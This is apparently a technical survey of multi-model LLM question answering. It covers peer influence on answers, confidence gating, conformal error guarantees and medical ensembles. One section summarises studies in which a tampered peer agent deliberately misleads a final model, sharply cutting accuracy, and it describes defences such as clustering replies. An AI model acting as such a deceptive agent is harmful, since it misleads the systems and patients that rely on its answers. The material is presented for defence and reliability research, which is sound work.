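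The receivers' written reasoning shows that they had often read the evidence before adopting a teammate's wrong answer. One question was which of two directors, Wayne Wang or W. D. Richter, is from the US. The passages describe Wang as Hong Kong-born and Richter as born in Connecticut. DeepSeek-V3.2 noted that the teammate "oddly picks Wayne Wang", then gave that answer "for consistency". Another question was when Birmingham City last beat Aston Villa. Without a teammate's message, the model found wins in 2005 and 2010 and chose the later one. With a message giving 2005 as the answer, it quoted only the 2005 match. Two annotators read 60 such traces from DeepSeek-V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, and judged that in nearly all of them the model cited relevant evidence before adopting the wrong answer.

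Messages can also correct a receiver's errors. On average across the experiment, showing the message to a receiver that had the evidence changed accuracy by −0.6 points (confidence interval −4.1 to +3.3), because gains and losses nearly cancelled out. The balance depended on how accurate the receiver was without the message. On 2WikiMultihopQA, GPT-4o-mini answered 67 of 120 questions correctly alone. With the message, it got 1 of those wrong but answered 29 others correctly. Kimi K2.6 answered 99 correctly alone, and with the message it lost 9 of those and gained 3 others. With stronger peers, including GPT-5.4, the average effect was never negative.

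A message with a wrong answer can still help if it includes reasoning. When Kimi K2.6 was the peer on MuSiQue and answered wrong, its message lowered the receiver's score by 23 points on questions the receiver could solve and raised it by 19 on those it couldn't. For most of the questions that improved, Kimi's reasoning contained the right answer. When both peers are wrong, a final model that sees only their chosen options can't draw on their reasoning to find the right answer.

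The tests supplied every passage needed to answer each question. A medical exam question comes with no passages, so the final model can check a peer's claim only against its own knowledge. The tests did not measure whether this makes the model easier to mislead.

### When all the peers agree

In *Easier to Mislead Than to Correct*, Qu, Fu and Hu (2026) studied how models respond to groups of peers rather than single messages. Four models with 7 to 9 billion parameters answered 2,500 multiple-choice questions, then saw the answers of six simulated peers and answered again. The peers stated their choices without reasons, in lines such as "I go with (B)." In the baseline, three peers chose the right option and the other three each chose a different wrong one.

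When all six peers gave the same wrong answer, the rate of harmful revision rose from 15.6% to 62.9%. When all six were right, beneficial revision rose from 32.7% to 51.5%. These averages hide very different models:

| Model | Harmful: mixed peers | Harmful: all wrong | Beneficial: mixed peers | Beneficial: all right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 4.1% | 95.5% | 55.6% | 98.2% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 17.8% | 79.6% | 44.0% | 59.0% |
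| Mistral-7B | 51.7% | 61.3% | 24.4% | 39.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 10.5% | 18.4% | 3.2% | 5.0% |

Qwen adopts a unanimous group's answer nearly every time, whether or not it is correct. Gemma rarely changes its answer, so consulting peers would do it little harm and almost no good. A designer therefore can't assume that different final models will respond to peers in the same way.

The paper's title overstates the result for Qwen. Qwen's harmful revisions rose by 91 points and its beneficial ones by 43, but the increases differ only because the baselines did. The right answer had the most votes in the mixed group, so harmful revisions were rare there and beneficial ones were already common. With unanimous peers, the two rates are almost equal. For the other three models, the harmful rate is higher even without subtracting a baseline.

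Question difficulty could account for part of that remaining gap. A model can make a harmful revision only on a question it first got right, and a beneficial one only on a question it first got wrong, and the questions it got wrong are probably harder. Seeing a peer's answer letter without an explanation may be enough to make a model abandon a right answer, but not enough to help it work out why another option is better. Some revisions have nothing to do with the peers' choices. When all six peers said they weren't sure, Mistral and Llama still changed 44% of their answers, compared with 7% for Qwen.

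Job titles had an effect, unlike the source labels in the experiment by Gong and colleagues. Giving one of the six peers a title such as "team leader" raised harmful revision in mixed groups from 15.6% to 20.6% and slightly lowered beneficial revision. A title such as "research director" implies more expertise than "teammate", and these peers offered no arguments that could outweigh the title.

Wrong peers also swayed models whose first answer was wrong. When six peers agreed on a wrong option, 56.8% of the initially wrong answers changed to that option. Models in Sajjadi Mohammadabadi's debates converged on wrong answers too.

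Results from small models, simulated peers and groups of six may not carry over to a system with two or three strong peers. But Qu and colleagues cite earlier findings that models give in to peers more often on questions where their own confidence is low, and a gate sends the final model exactly those questions.

### Do stronger models resist?

*When Agents "Misremember" Collectively* (Xu, An and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models and found that none was immune to other agents' wrong answers, though some resisted them better than others. Each model first answered 4,838 questions alone. It then read a conversation in which other agents argued for a plausible wrong answer and supported it with invented details. In one version the agents simply agreed with each other, and in the other they played roles, such as an expert who endorses the claim and a doubter who comes to accept it. The table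 shows the share of each model's initially right answers that became wrong after it read the conversation.

| Model | Agents simply agree | Agents play roles |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 15.5% | 35.2% |
| GPT-5 | 27.4% | 31.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 40.3% | 49.1% |
| GPT-4o | 46.0% | 56.0% |
| Qwen3-235B | 67.0% | 68.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 67.9% | 66.8% |

The largest Qwen3 model resisted misleading answers no better than one with a thirtieth of its parameters, so size alone does not protect a model. For GPT-4o-mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a single agent instructed to mislead overturned about 37% of correct answers, and seven such agents overturned about 56%. Honest peers that happen to be wrong should overturn fewer.

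Honest peers can also lower accuracy, as Wynn, Satija and Hadfield (2025) found in *Talk Isn't Always Cheap*, a study of debates among GPT-4o-mini, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. They formed ten teams of three, some with three copies of one model, and compared a vote on the first answers with a vote after two rounds of debate. On everyday knowledge questions, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten teams. Across all three benchmarks, it lowered 21 of 30 scores, though many of the differences are within the noise. The largest drop was on MMLU, where a team of one Llama and two Mistral models fell from 40% to 28%. The team with one of each model improved on MMLU, from 57.8% to 63.4%.

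When models changed their answers, they went from right to wrong more often than from wrong to right. A model was most likely to drop a right answer when no other model shared it, as happens when a final model is right but its two peers agree on a wrong option.

### Remedies inside the prompt

The simplest precaution is to have the final model answer before it sees the peers' answers. It did so in experiments by Qu and colleagues, Wynn and colleagues, and Xu and colleagues, but still changed many right answers. Gong and colleagues found no significant difference on three benchmarks between answering before reading the message and never seeing it. The early answer is still worth recording, because a program can use it later even if the model changes its answer.

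In the experiment by Qu and colleagues, prompting models to reason step by step or to reflect before finalising their answers made them less likely to revise their answers, but hardly any better at telling good advice from bad. When peers were unanimously wrong, harmful revision fell from 63.9% to 36.5% with reasoning and 41.2% with reflection. When peers were unanimously right, beneficial revision fell from 52.7% to 32.5% with reasoning and 33.4% with reflection. The ratio of beneficial to harmful revision was 0.82 with neither prompt, 0.89 with reasoning and 0.81 with reflection.

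Gong and colleagues found that the benefit of reasoning depended on where the error came from. On HotpotQA, reasoning reduced DeepSeek-V3.2's loss rate from 45% to 9% when the experimenters had planted a wrong conclusion in the peer's message. When the peer had made the mistake itself, reasoning did not significantly improve any of the four models they tested, and GPT-5.4's loss rate rose from 15% to 32%. A planted error is probably easier to spot because it clashes with the rest of the message. Tests that rely on planted errors may therefore overstate the benefit of reasoning.

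General warnings do little. Telling GPT-4o-mini that the evidence takes precedence over the draft reduced its losses on the 64 HotpotQA questions from 17 to 16. When Wynn and colleagues told models they would earn a payoff for each correct answer, harmful revisions increased in many cases.

Longer instructions that prescribe a procedure worked better. Xu and colleagues told models to start from their own knowledge, compare the other agents' claims with it, and justify any departure from it. This reduced GPT-4o's losses from 46.0% to 17.8% when the other agents simply agreed, and from 56.0% to 17.0% when they played roles. A prompt to look for signs of persuasion in the conversation reduced the losses to 26.5% and 25.2%. But the other agents were always wrong in these tests, so a model that ignored them would have scored best.

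They fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on examples of successful resistance, which lowered its losses to misleading role-playing agents from 99.5% to 18.2%. But when the group argued for the right answer, this model abandoned 38.5% of the right answers it had given alone. Adding examples in which the group was right lowered that figure to 1.1%, while losses to misleading groups rose only slightly, to 21.5%. Anyone who trains a final model, as Zhao and colleagues did for mathematics, needs both kinds of example.

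The most effective prompt change that Gong and colleagues tried was adding a note about the specific error in a peer's answer. The note included the answer and the evidence that contradicted it, and accuracy rose significantly on BIRD and MuSiQue. A note about an invented error didn't help, so the gain came from the information rather than the tone of alarm. The experimenters already knew the right answers, but in use another model or program would have to find the error first.

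### Removing suspect messages

If a detector can tell that a message is probably wrong, the system can drop the message instead of arguing with it. However, it will also drop some right messages. Let p be the detector's precision, the share of flagged messages that really are wrong. Let G be the gain in accuracy from removing a wrong message and L the loss from removing a right one. Removal pays only if pG > (1 − p)L, or

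p > L/(G + L)

Gong and colleagues used Gemini 2.5 Pro as the detector and GPT-4o-mini as both peer and receiver. The table applies the formula to their results. They report break-even precisions for BIRD and 2WikiMultihopQA, and the MuSiQue value follows from their other figures.

| | BIRD | MuSiQue | 2WikiMultihopQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of messages that are wrong | 61% | 44% | 13% |
| Gain from removing a wrong message (G) | 10.9 points | 6.7 points | 1.7 points |
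| Loss from removing a right message (L) | 20.7 points | 18.9 points | 25.4 points |
| Precision needed | 66% | 74% | 94% |
| Precision achieved | 91.8% | 81.1% | 35.0% |
| Share of wrong messages found | 61% | 43% | 44% |
| Change in accuracy with removal | +6.0 points | +1.4 points | −1.2 points |

The last row has the sign that the formula predicts in each column, although the samples are small and the detector flagged only 20 messages on 2WikiMultihopQA. When the peer is good, most of the messages the detector flags will be false alarms, and each false alarm discards useful help.

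The detector, Gemini, was also a much stronger model than the receiver, so a designer could have asked it the question directly. Passing flagged questions to a new model that never saw the message did better than removal alone on all three benchmarks, with gains of 9.3, 7.5 and 2.7 points. The new model's own accuracy accounted for most of the variation in this benefit, but not all of it. GPT-4.1-mini is about as accurate as GPT-4o-mini on BIRD, but on the questions where the peer was wrong, it scored 17.4 points higher than GPT-4o-mini did with the message, while removing the message and asking GPT-4o-mini again gained 10.9 points.

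### Letting a program decide

Having a program count the votes removes the risk of persuasion, because no model reads another's answer. With two peers, the program can keep the primary model's first answer unless both peers agree on a different one. If the primary model is right on 44% of the 250 escalated questions in the table of cases, independently of the peers, the program corrects the 28 answers where the primary model is wrong and both peers are right. It replaces a right answer with a wrong one on the 20 questions where the primary model is right and both peers choose the same wrong option, so the net gain is 8 questions.

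A final model that revised at the average rates Qu and colleagues measured would correct only about 15 of the 28 and spoil about 13 of the 20, for a net gain of 2. It could outperform the program only by doing well on the other questions, above all the 124 splits, where a right answer is available but lacks a majority.

Peers often outvote a model that has the right answer. In *Minority Sentinel* (2026), three agents debated 1,754 questions and ended split two to one on 686 of them. The lone agent was right on 175 of those 686 (25.5%). A majority vote would lose all 175 right answers, or 10% of the whole test. *PoTRE* (2026) reports that a final model which read the candidates' reasoning recovered 22% to 41% of the right answers a vote would have rejected, depending on the model.

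But a model willing to side with the minority will also overturn some correct majority answers. Suppose a final model recovered 30% of the 175 correct answers that were outvoted, or about 53. The majority was right on at most 511 of the split questions. If the model overturned more than 53 of those, roughly one in ten, a plain vote would have done better. The harmful revision rates above are mostly higher than one in ten, but they come from groups in which the wrong side was unanimous.

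### A deliberately deceptive peer

A peer might also mislead on purpose, for instance because someone has tampered with it. Wolf, Yoon and Bogunovic (2025), in *This Is Your Doge, If It Please You*, tested this in a Mixture-of-Agents system in which six agents in two layers advise a final model. The system answered hard reading-comprehension questions, and the final model couldn't see the text. In the worst case, where each agent had only part of the text, one deceptive agent cut accuracy from 92.8% to 44.3%. The final model scored 37.9% with no advice.

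The loss was much smaller when every agent except the final model had the full text. One deceptive agent then lowered accuracy from 97.4% to 87.8% with Llama 3.1 70B as the final model, and from 98.2% to 71.8% with the 8-billion-parameter version. These smaller losses are the better guide to a gated system, where the peers normally all see the whole question. They may still be too high, because the final model in a gated system normally sees the question too. But the honest agents in the experiment knew the right answer, an unusual advantage that may have reduced the losses.

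In *Among Us*, Yang, Ding and colleagues (2026) added one malicious model to a pool of five normal ones. Performance fell the most with routers, by up to 35%, because a router may send a question to the malicious model alone. It fell by at most 4.8% with debate and 7.1% with a system in which models comment on each other's answers. An outside model that scored the first replies and disabled the lowest-scoring models restored about 95% of the original performance on average.

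Wolf and colleagues tried defences that need no outside judge. The best one grouped the replies by similarity and discarded the smaller group before the final model read them, which raised accuracy in the worst case from 44% to 82%. Another ran the final model on every subset of the replies, discarded the smaller group of resulting answers, and reached 80%. Both methods assume that most agents are honest, and both would discard the right answer if only one honest agent gave it. They also need at least three replies, because when there are only two peers and one is lying, the lie looks like an ordinary disagreement to the final model.

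## What can be done about confident mistakes that are never escalated?

Peer models can only help with questions that reach them. If the primary model is wrong but its confidence score clears the threshold, the user gets a wrong answer with no sign of doubt.

Qazi, Ali and colleagues tested how such answers affect doctors' diagnostic reasoning in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (*NEJM AI*, 2026), a randomized trial. Forty-four physicians in Pakistan, each with 20 hours of training in using AI, diagnosed six invented cases and could choose to consult GPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the physicians, the researchers had inserted serious errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. This group scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the group given error-free recommendations. After statistical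 adjustment, the difference was 14.0 points (confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7).

If the three altered cases account for the whole loss, it was about 28 points on each. According to NEJM Clinician, only about 70% of the participants consulted the model, so the effect on those who read a wrong recommendation was probably larger. However, the trial had no group without AI, so part of the difference may come from good advice that one group missed rather than harm from bad advice. The trial also didn't test whether a warning next to the wrong recommendations would have helped.

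### Why agreement can't reveal a repeated mistake

Five identical wrong answers get the same agreement score as five identical right ones, so a gate based only on agreement must either accept every unanimous answer or escalate every one. Among unanimous answers, the AUROC of agreement is always 0.5.

Drawing more samples helps only if the model has some doubt. If each sample independently gives the same wrong answer with probability q, k samples all give it with probability qᵏ. If q is 0.95, this is 77% with five samples and 8% with 50. If q is 0.999, it is still 95% with 50 samples. Rewording the prompt may not help much either. Participants in Ding's study wrote their own prompts, yet on 28% of the GPQA questions GPT-4.1 was confidently wrong for every participant who ran the question. Usually only two or three did.

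*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared mistakes that a model repeated in all 15 samples with mistakes that varied between samples. For Llama-3.1-8B on science questions, semantic entropy separated varying mistakes from right answers with an AUROC of 0.88. For repeated mistakes, the AUROC was 0.46, slightly worse than chance, because some right answers vary a little and repeated mistakes don't. The AUROC for token probabilities dropped less, from 0.82 on varying mistakes to 0.63 on repeated ones. Larger models made far fewer varying mistakes than smaller models, but about as many repeated mistakes.

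Extended reasoning seems to have a similar effect. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models on five benchmarks with reasoning mode on and off. With reasoning on, the models made fewer errors, but two wrong answers to the same question were more likely to match in all ten comparisons. For the 8-billion-parameter model on GPQA, the probability of a match rose from 65% to 77%. A gate therefore has fewer errors to catch when the model reasons, but disagreement between samples is less likely to reveal those that remain.

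The most detailed medical evidence comes from Wang, Wang and Yang (2026), in *Unanimously Wrong*. They used a published question-answering system that samples eight answers from a single model, Qwen3-8B. If the answers disagree, the system searches a medical library, adds what it finds to the prompt and samples again, for up to eight rounds. The table shows how often all eight answers agreed before any search.

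| Benchmark | Unanimous at once | Wrong among these |
|---|---|---|
| MedQA | 59% | 13.4% |
| MMLU-Pro, medical questions | 59% | 17.7% |
| MedMCQA | 55% | 22.3% |
| MedXpertQA (expert-level questions) | 29% | 79.0% |

The eight samples all come from one model, so these figures don't show how often another model would have disagreed. On MedQA, 100 of the 746 unanimous answers (13.4%) were wrong, and these errors covered about 8% of all the test questions. Unanimity is still somewhat informative there, because 58.2% of answers were wrong when the samples needed four rounds to agree. On MedXpertQA, a gate that accepted unanimous answers would return mostly wrong ones.

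### ProbeGuard: challenging a unanimous answer

Wang and colleagues designed ProbeGuard to find the wrong answers among the unanimous ones. It has two tests.

The first compares the reasons behind the eight identical answers. A fixed rule extracts the concluding sentences of each explanation, using cue words such as "therefore" and "most likely". As with semantic entropy, a smaller language model then checks the conclusions in pairs, here by estimating e_ij, the probability that conclusion i implies conclusion j. The score is the average, over all 28 pairs, of the lower of the two probabilities:

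min(e_ij, e_ji)

The idea is that samples based on knowledge of the answer will cite the same mechanism, while samples that share a misconception will each give a different justification.

The second test looks for evidence against the answer:

1. The model writes two to four search queries meant to challenge the unanimous answer.
2. The system's usual search engine retrieves up to eight documents.
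3. The model answers eight more times with these documents in the prompt. The instructions ask it to re-examine its answer critically, but "do not change your answer unless the evidence genuinely warrants it".
4. A program computes the keep rate, the share of the eight new answers that match the original one.

In one case, a patient developed pneumonia after a week in hospital for a stroke. All eight sampled answers were *Streptococcus pneumoniae*, the usual cause outside hospitals. The model searched for information on infections caught in hospital, and with the retrieved documents all eight answers changed to *Staphylococcus aureus*, which was correct, so the keep rate was 0. On a question about an antibody's function, all eight answers were correct and stayed the same, so the keep rate was 1.

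Comparing the reasons in the explanations, as the first test does, would probably not have flagged the pneumonia answer, because all eight explanations wrongly assumed that the patient had caught an ordinary infection outside hospital. The extracted conclusions also often just restate the chosen option. On MedQA, this test alone separated right from wrong unanimous answers with an AUROC of only 0.587.

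### How well do the challenges work?

Wang and colleagues count an answer as flipped if most of the eight new answers no longer match it. Across three benchmarks, 14.0% to 26.5% of wrong unanimous answers flipped, compared with 3.3% to 5.5% of right ones. They also ran three control conditions on the 746 MedQA answers:

| Instruction | Documents | Wrong answers flipped | Right answers flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
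| Challenge the answer | evidence against it | 14.0% | 4.2% |
| Challenge the answer | none | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Challenge the answer | about other questions | 1.0% | 0.2% |
| Neutral | evidence against it | 12.0% | 3.6% |

The documents clearly cause the flips, and the tone of the instruction has little effect. But no condition used documents retrieved for the same question without trying to contradict the answer. In the pneumonia case, the documents mainly drew attention to a detail in the question that the samples had not used, and a plain search might have done the same.

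On MedQA, the challenge flipped 14 of the 100 wrong answers and about 27 of the 646 right ones. Two thirds of the flipped answers were therefore right to begin with, and adopting the new answers would have lowered accuracy. A flip is better used as a reason to withhold an answer than to replace it. Even then, it would miss most of the errors, because 86 of the 100 wrong answers did not change.

The keep rate has an AUROC of 0.642 on MedQA, and combining it with the comparison of reasons raises this to 0.685. Any vote count scores 0.5 on the same questions, but the average log-probability of the model's own tokens reaches 0.680 with no extra calls. Using all three signals gives 0.730. A designer with access to token probabilities should try them first, but only within the unanimous group, because the average log-probability was worse than chance over all MedQA questions, at 0.400.

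The challenge takes a median of 114 seconds per unanimous question, on top of the 72 seconds the system needs to answer, so these questions take about 2.6 times as long. The extra work goes to the questions on which the model seemed most certain, which are the ones a gate normally spares.

Asking a peer model may test for these mistakes with fewer calls, since it takes one call and ProbeGuard makes nine extra calls per unanimous question. Wang and colleagues didn't compare the two methods. Tan and colleagues found that Llama-3.1-70B consistently repeated only 9.6% of the mistakes that Qwen2.5-14B had repeated in every sample. This is encouraging, but Llama is five times as large, and models share wrong answers much more often on multiple-choice tests. Tan and colleagues also trained a detector on the internal numbers of a second model as it read the first model's answer. Combining it with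 a detector trained on the first model raised the AUROC for detecting Llama-3.1-8B's repeated mistakes from 0.79 to 0.87.

### Setting a threshold with a guarantee

Even a mediocre confidence score can be enough to guarantee a maximum error rate, if the system may decline to answer. In the earlier example, a hospital set a 10% limit on errors. Its system answered directly when at least four of five samples agreed, because only 14 of 160 such test answers (about 9%) were wrong. With so few test questions, the true error rate could still be above the limit.

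*Learn then Test* (2021) treats the choice of threshold as a series of statistical tests. Suppose the true error rate above a threshold were exactly the limit α. The probability of finding E or fewer errors among n test answers would then be

p = P(Bin(n, α) ≤ E) = Σ C(n, i) × αⁱ × (1 − α)ⁿ⁻ⁱ, summed from i = 0 to E

where Bin(n, α) is the number of errors among n answers that are each wrong with probability α, and C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose i of the n answers. If p is very small, luck is a poor explanation for the low error count, and the threshold passes. In the example, p is 0.36. A hospital with a true error rate of 10% would see a result this good more than a third of the time, so the threshold fails.

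Testing more thresholds makes it more likely that a bad one will pass by luck. To keep the overall risk of approving a bad threshold below δ when testing K thresholds, each must have a p-value of at most δ/K. With the four thresholds in the example and a δ of 5%, that limit is 0.0125.

| Answer directly if | Errors | p for a 10% limit | p for a 15% limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| all five samples agree | 6 of 120 | 0.038 | 0.0005 |
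| at least four agree | 14 of 160 | 0.36 | 0.0134 |

The other two thresholds had observed error rates above 15%, so they fail. No threshold passes for the 10% limit. For the 15% limit, the hospital may answer only the 120 unanimous questions, because the second threshold narrowly fails. With probability at least 1 − δ, the true selective risk is then no higher than α. This guarantee applies to the answers as a group and doesn't make any single answer more trustworthy.

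*Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees* (Dong and Shinnou, 2026) uses an equivalent method. For each threshold, it computes the highest error rate compatible with the test results and accepts the threshold if that rate is within the limit. If no threshold qualifies, the program reports that the limit is unattainable. The printed algorithm omits a step used in the proof, dividing δ by the number of thresholds, so anyone who implemented it as printed would lose the guarantee.

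### What the guarantee costs

Wang and colleagues applied the binomial test separately to questions whose answers were unanimous at once and questions whose answers reached agreement later. They tried 20 thresholds for each group and divided a δ of 5% evenly across all 40, so each threshold had to pass at 0.00125. They used half of the MedQA questions to choose thresholds and the other half to check them, and averaged the results over 50 random splits. With a 15% limit on the error rate, ProbeGuard answered 55.3% of the unanimous questions, or about 32% of the whole test, and 9.0% of those answers were wrong. The error rate stayed within the limit in all 50 splits.

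But only 13.4% of the unanimous answers were wrong, so a system that answered all of them would also have met the 15% error limit. There were too few test questions to prove this. With more unanimous questions for choosing the threshold (875 in total), coverage rose to 89.2%. A 10% limit also became possible, but only for 21.9% of unanimous questions.

A simple identity in *Auditing the Judge* (2026) shows what the refusals achieved. If a share π₀ of all answers is wrong, and the system withholds a share b of the answers that contains a share R of the errors, then

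error rate among released answers = π₀ × (1 − R)/(1 − b)

Withholding 44.7% of answers lowers the error rate from 13.4% to 9.0%, so R, the share of wrong answers withheld, is about 63%. For all 746 unanimous answers, that means withholding about 63 wrong answers and 270 right ones, or more than four right answers for each wrong one.

A perfect detector would withhold only wrong answers. Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, uses this to calculate the smallest share of questions that any method must refuse:

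(error rate − limit)/(1 − limit)

To meet a 10% error limit on MedQA's unanimous answers, a perfect detector would have to refuse 3.8% of them. ProbeGuard refused 78%, because its score was weak and there were too few test questions. On MedXpertQA, 79.0% of unanimous answers were wrong, so even a perfect detector would have to refuse three quarters of them to meet a 15% limit.

All of this assumes that future questions come from the same distribution as those used to choose the threshold. A hospital that calibrates on exam questions and then answers questions about its patients has no guarantee. When Kotte applied thresholds chosen on one dataset to another whose overall error rate was above the limit, selective risk exceeded the limit in 14 of 16 cases. In *SHIFT-JEV* (2026), which tested decision models on shifted data, even the best rules exceeded a 10% limit in two or three of 27 tests.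 When Wang and colleagues pooled the calibration questions from MedQA and MMLU-Pro, no threshold passed at any limit they tried.

### Checking confident answers at random

A much simpler safeguard is to escalate a random sample of the answers that pass the gate, but this corrects few errors. In the earlier example, the gate accepted 750 of 1,000 answers, and 110 of those were wrong. Escalating a random 5% of the accepted answers would catch five or six errors. By the identity above, the error rate among the rest would stay the same, because the sample would contain about 5% of the errors as well as 5% of the answers.

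A hospital that reviews only escalated answers cannot measure how often the confident ones are wrong. Choi, Kuai and colleagues (2026), in *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy*, describe how to estimate that error rate with few expert labels. They divide the answers into bands by stated confidence, check a random sample from each band, and weight each band's accuracy by its share of all answers. The confidence ratings don't have to be calibrated, because they only define the bands.

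With 200 checked answers, this method estimated GPT-5.5's accuracy on MMLU-Pro (80.5%) with a typical error of 2.5 percentage points. Checking equal numbers from each band raised the error to 4.6 points, because most answers fell into a few large bands. Checking 200 answers at random without using bands would give an error of about 2.8 points, by the standard error formula, so the random selection matters much more than the bands. The checked answers can also be used as calibration questions, and ProbeGuard needed more of those.

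A peer model can't easily replace the human checker. Choi and colleagues calculated how many human labels a model judge would save after counting those needed to measure the judge's error rates. Even under favourable assumptions, only 6 of 56 pairings of judge and judged model saved any labels on MMLU-Pro. Claude Sonnet 5 judged GPT-5.5's answers correctly 84% of the time, but using it would have required four times as many human labels as checking the answers directly. When most answers are right, a judge can score well by accepting nearly everything, including the mistakes.

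### Rules for dangerous topics

Random checks are as likely to select a question about the name of a bone as one about lithium toxicity. A system can also escalate every question on certain topics, such as drug interactions or doses, regardless of confidence. In the lithium example, this rule would send the question to the peers even if all five samples had said amlodipine.

Wang and colleagues found some evidence that confident errors cluster by topic. In emergency medicine, 26.2% of the unanimous MedQA answers were wrong, about twice the average. It was the only specialty in which ProbeGuard exceeded its error limit, with 19.1% errors among the answers it released. But the 26.2% comes from only 42 questions, and with 11 specialties, at least one would look this bad by chance about one time in five. A designer has better reason to choose topics for escalation by how much harm a wrong answer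 could do than by these error rates.

Letting the peers overrule the primary model is also risky here, because most confident answers are right. If 13.4% are wrong, overruling raises accuracy only if the peers correct wrong answers at more than 6.5 times the rate at which they change right answers to wrong ones. It is safer to pass the question to a person when a peer disagrees.

### Referring questions to a person

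Wang and colleagues propose that a hospital refer every withheld question to a clinician, along with the documents that challenged the answer and a record of any disagreement. They haven't tested whether clinicians find this material useful. The workload could be heavy, since about two thirds of the MedQA questions would go to a clinician if ProbeGuard released only the unanimous answers that passed at the 15% limit.

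People who review a model's answers can also adopt its mistakes. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions from a supposed AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the system credibility, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists gave the correct rating 80% of the time when the suggestion was correct and 20% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the drop was from 82% to 46%. A gated system whose direct answers are usually right could build up the same trust.

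A hospital could have clinicians record their own diagnosis before seeing the model's. This precaution did little for language models that read their peers' answers. Neither the mammogram experiment nor the physician trial tested it on people.

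## Does consulting several models reduce errors in medicine and law?

A convincing test of gated escalation would give the same few thousand questions to four systems: the primary model alone, the primary model with enough extra samples to match the gated system's compute, an ensemble that consults every model on every question, and the gated system. None of the medical or legal studies below makes all of these comparisons. Most test ensembles without a gate, so they can show whether consulting other models helps, but not whether a confidence score can identify when to consult them.

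### Medical systems with a gate

Evidence on gated systems is limited. CURE's results don't clearly show a gain over its primary model. iMAD raised accuracy on MedQA, but it used copies of one model, so its result doesn't show whether consulting models from other developers helps.

In *Collaboration among Multiple Large Language Models for Medical Question Answering*, Shang, Chang and Yang (2025) had three models consult each other only when their answers differed. Two were Med42 and ClinicalCamel, medical versions of Llama 2 with 70 billion parameters each, and the third was the general-purpose Mixtral 8x7B. Each model answered 305 sample questions from the US medical licensing exam ten times, and its most frequent answer to each question counted as its vote. When the votes differed, each model read a summary of all three models' reasoning and answered ten more times. After two rounds of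 this, the models agreed on 83% of the questions, up from 51%.

| Model | Before discussion | After discussion | Net gain in questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Med42 | 71.5% | 76.7% | 16 |
| ClinicalCamel | 68.9% | 75.4% | 20 |
| Mixtral | 71.5% | 77.4% | 18 |

Mixtral's gain is probably real. By Miller's formula for paired results, chance could explain it only if at least 84 of Mixtral's answers had switched between right and wrong, which is more than half of the about 150 questions that the models discussed.

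It is less clear that the discussion caused the improvement. Shang and colleagues don't report how a plain vote among the three models would have scored, though they could have taken one before the discussion began. They also gave the team more samples. Each model alone had ten per question, while the team drew 30 before any discussion and at least 45 on average. The gate saves little computation here because the system needs all 30 answers to detect disagreement.

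Agreement after the discussion didn't guarantee a right answer either. The three models ended up agreeing on 252 of the 305 questions, but ClinicalCamel got only 230 of the 305 right, so at least 22 of the agreed answers (9%) were wrong. When both other models disagreed with it, ClinicalCamel kept its answer only 13% of the time, compared with 45% for Med42 and 42% for Mixtral. ClinicalCamel was the least accurate of the three at the start, so switching answers helped it.

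### Ensembles without a gate

Larger studies have tested systems that consult several models on every question. Yang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Model Synergy for Ensemble Learning in Medical Question Answering*, combined four models of about 13 billion parameters each: Llama 2, Vicuna, MedAlpaca and MedLlama. Their system, LLM-Synergy, has two versions. One weights each model's vote by its record on training questions. The other first groups questions by similar content, then learns separate weights for each group.

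| Benchmark (test questions) | Best single model | One set of weights | Weights per group |
|---|---|---|---|
| MedMCQA (4,183) | 32.0% | 35.8% | 38.0% |
| MedQA (1,272) | 37.3% | 37.3% | 38.1% |
| PubMedQA (11,269) | 95.3% | 96.2% | 96.4% |

The 6-point gain on MedMCQA is more than five standard errors, so it isn't due to chance. The gain on MedQA is only 11 questions, which could easily be chance. But these models scored not far above guessing, which gives 25% on MedMCQA and 20% on this five-option version of MedQA. GPT-4, which Yang and colleagues left out of the ensemble, scored 71% on a sample of 200 MedMCQA questions. Samples of this size from the study look unreliable, since MedAlpaca scored 70% on 200 MedQA questions and 37% on the full test. Even so, switching to GPT-4 would almost certainly have prevented far more errors than combining the four small models did. The ensemble also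 took 6 to 12 seconds per question, compared with 1 to 2 seconds for a single model.

The PubMedQA result means little because the 11,269 test questions must come from the automatically generated set, where always answering yes scores about 93%. CURE's comparison with other systems probably includes scores from the generated questions too, since it lists the same MedQA and PubMedQA scores for Vicuna as this study.

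*Expertise-aware Multi-LLM Recruitment and Collaboration for Medical Decision-Making* (Bao, Peng and colleagues, 2025) reports the strongest result for consulting different models. Its system, EMRC, picks a team for each question from a pool of 13 open models with 8 to 34 billion parameters. It first uses 1,272 MedQA validation questions to measure each model's accuracy in nine medical departments and at three levels of difficulty. For a new question, one model identifies the department and difficulty, and the models with the best record on that kind of question form the team. Each member answers and rates its confidence. The member with the best record then looks for errors in all the answers, every member answers again, and a final model combines the results.

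| Test (questions) | Best pool member listed | Debate | GPT-4 (June 2023) | EMRC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MedQA (1,273) | 79.2% | 79.3% | 73.6% | 83.4% |
| Health questions from MMLU-Pro (818) | 68.6% | 68.8% | 71.8% | 74.5% |
| Israeli specialty exams, NEJMQA (655) | 64.4% | 67.9% | 66.4% | 71.9% |

EMRC beat the best listed member of its pool by 4.2 to 7.5 points, and each gain is more than two and a half standard errors. Its 2.7-point lead over GPT-4 on the MMLU-Pro questions could be due to chance. The comparison leaves out the individual scores of six of the 13 pool members, so one of those six may have scored higher than the best listed member.

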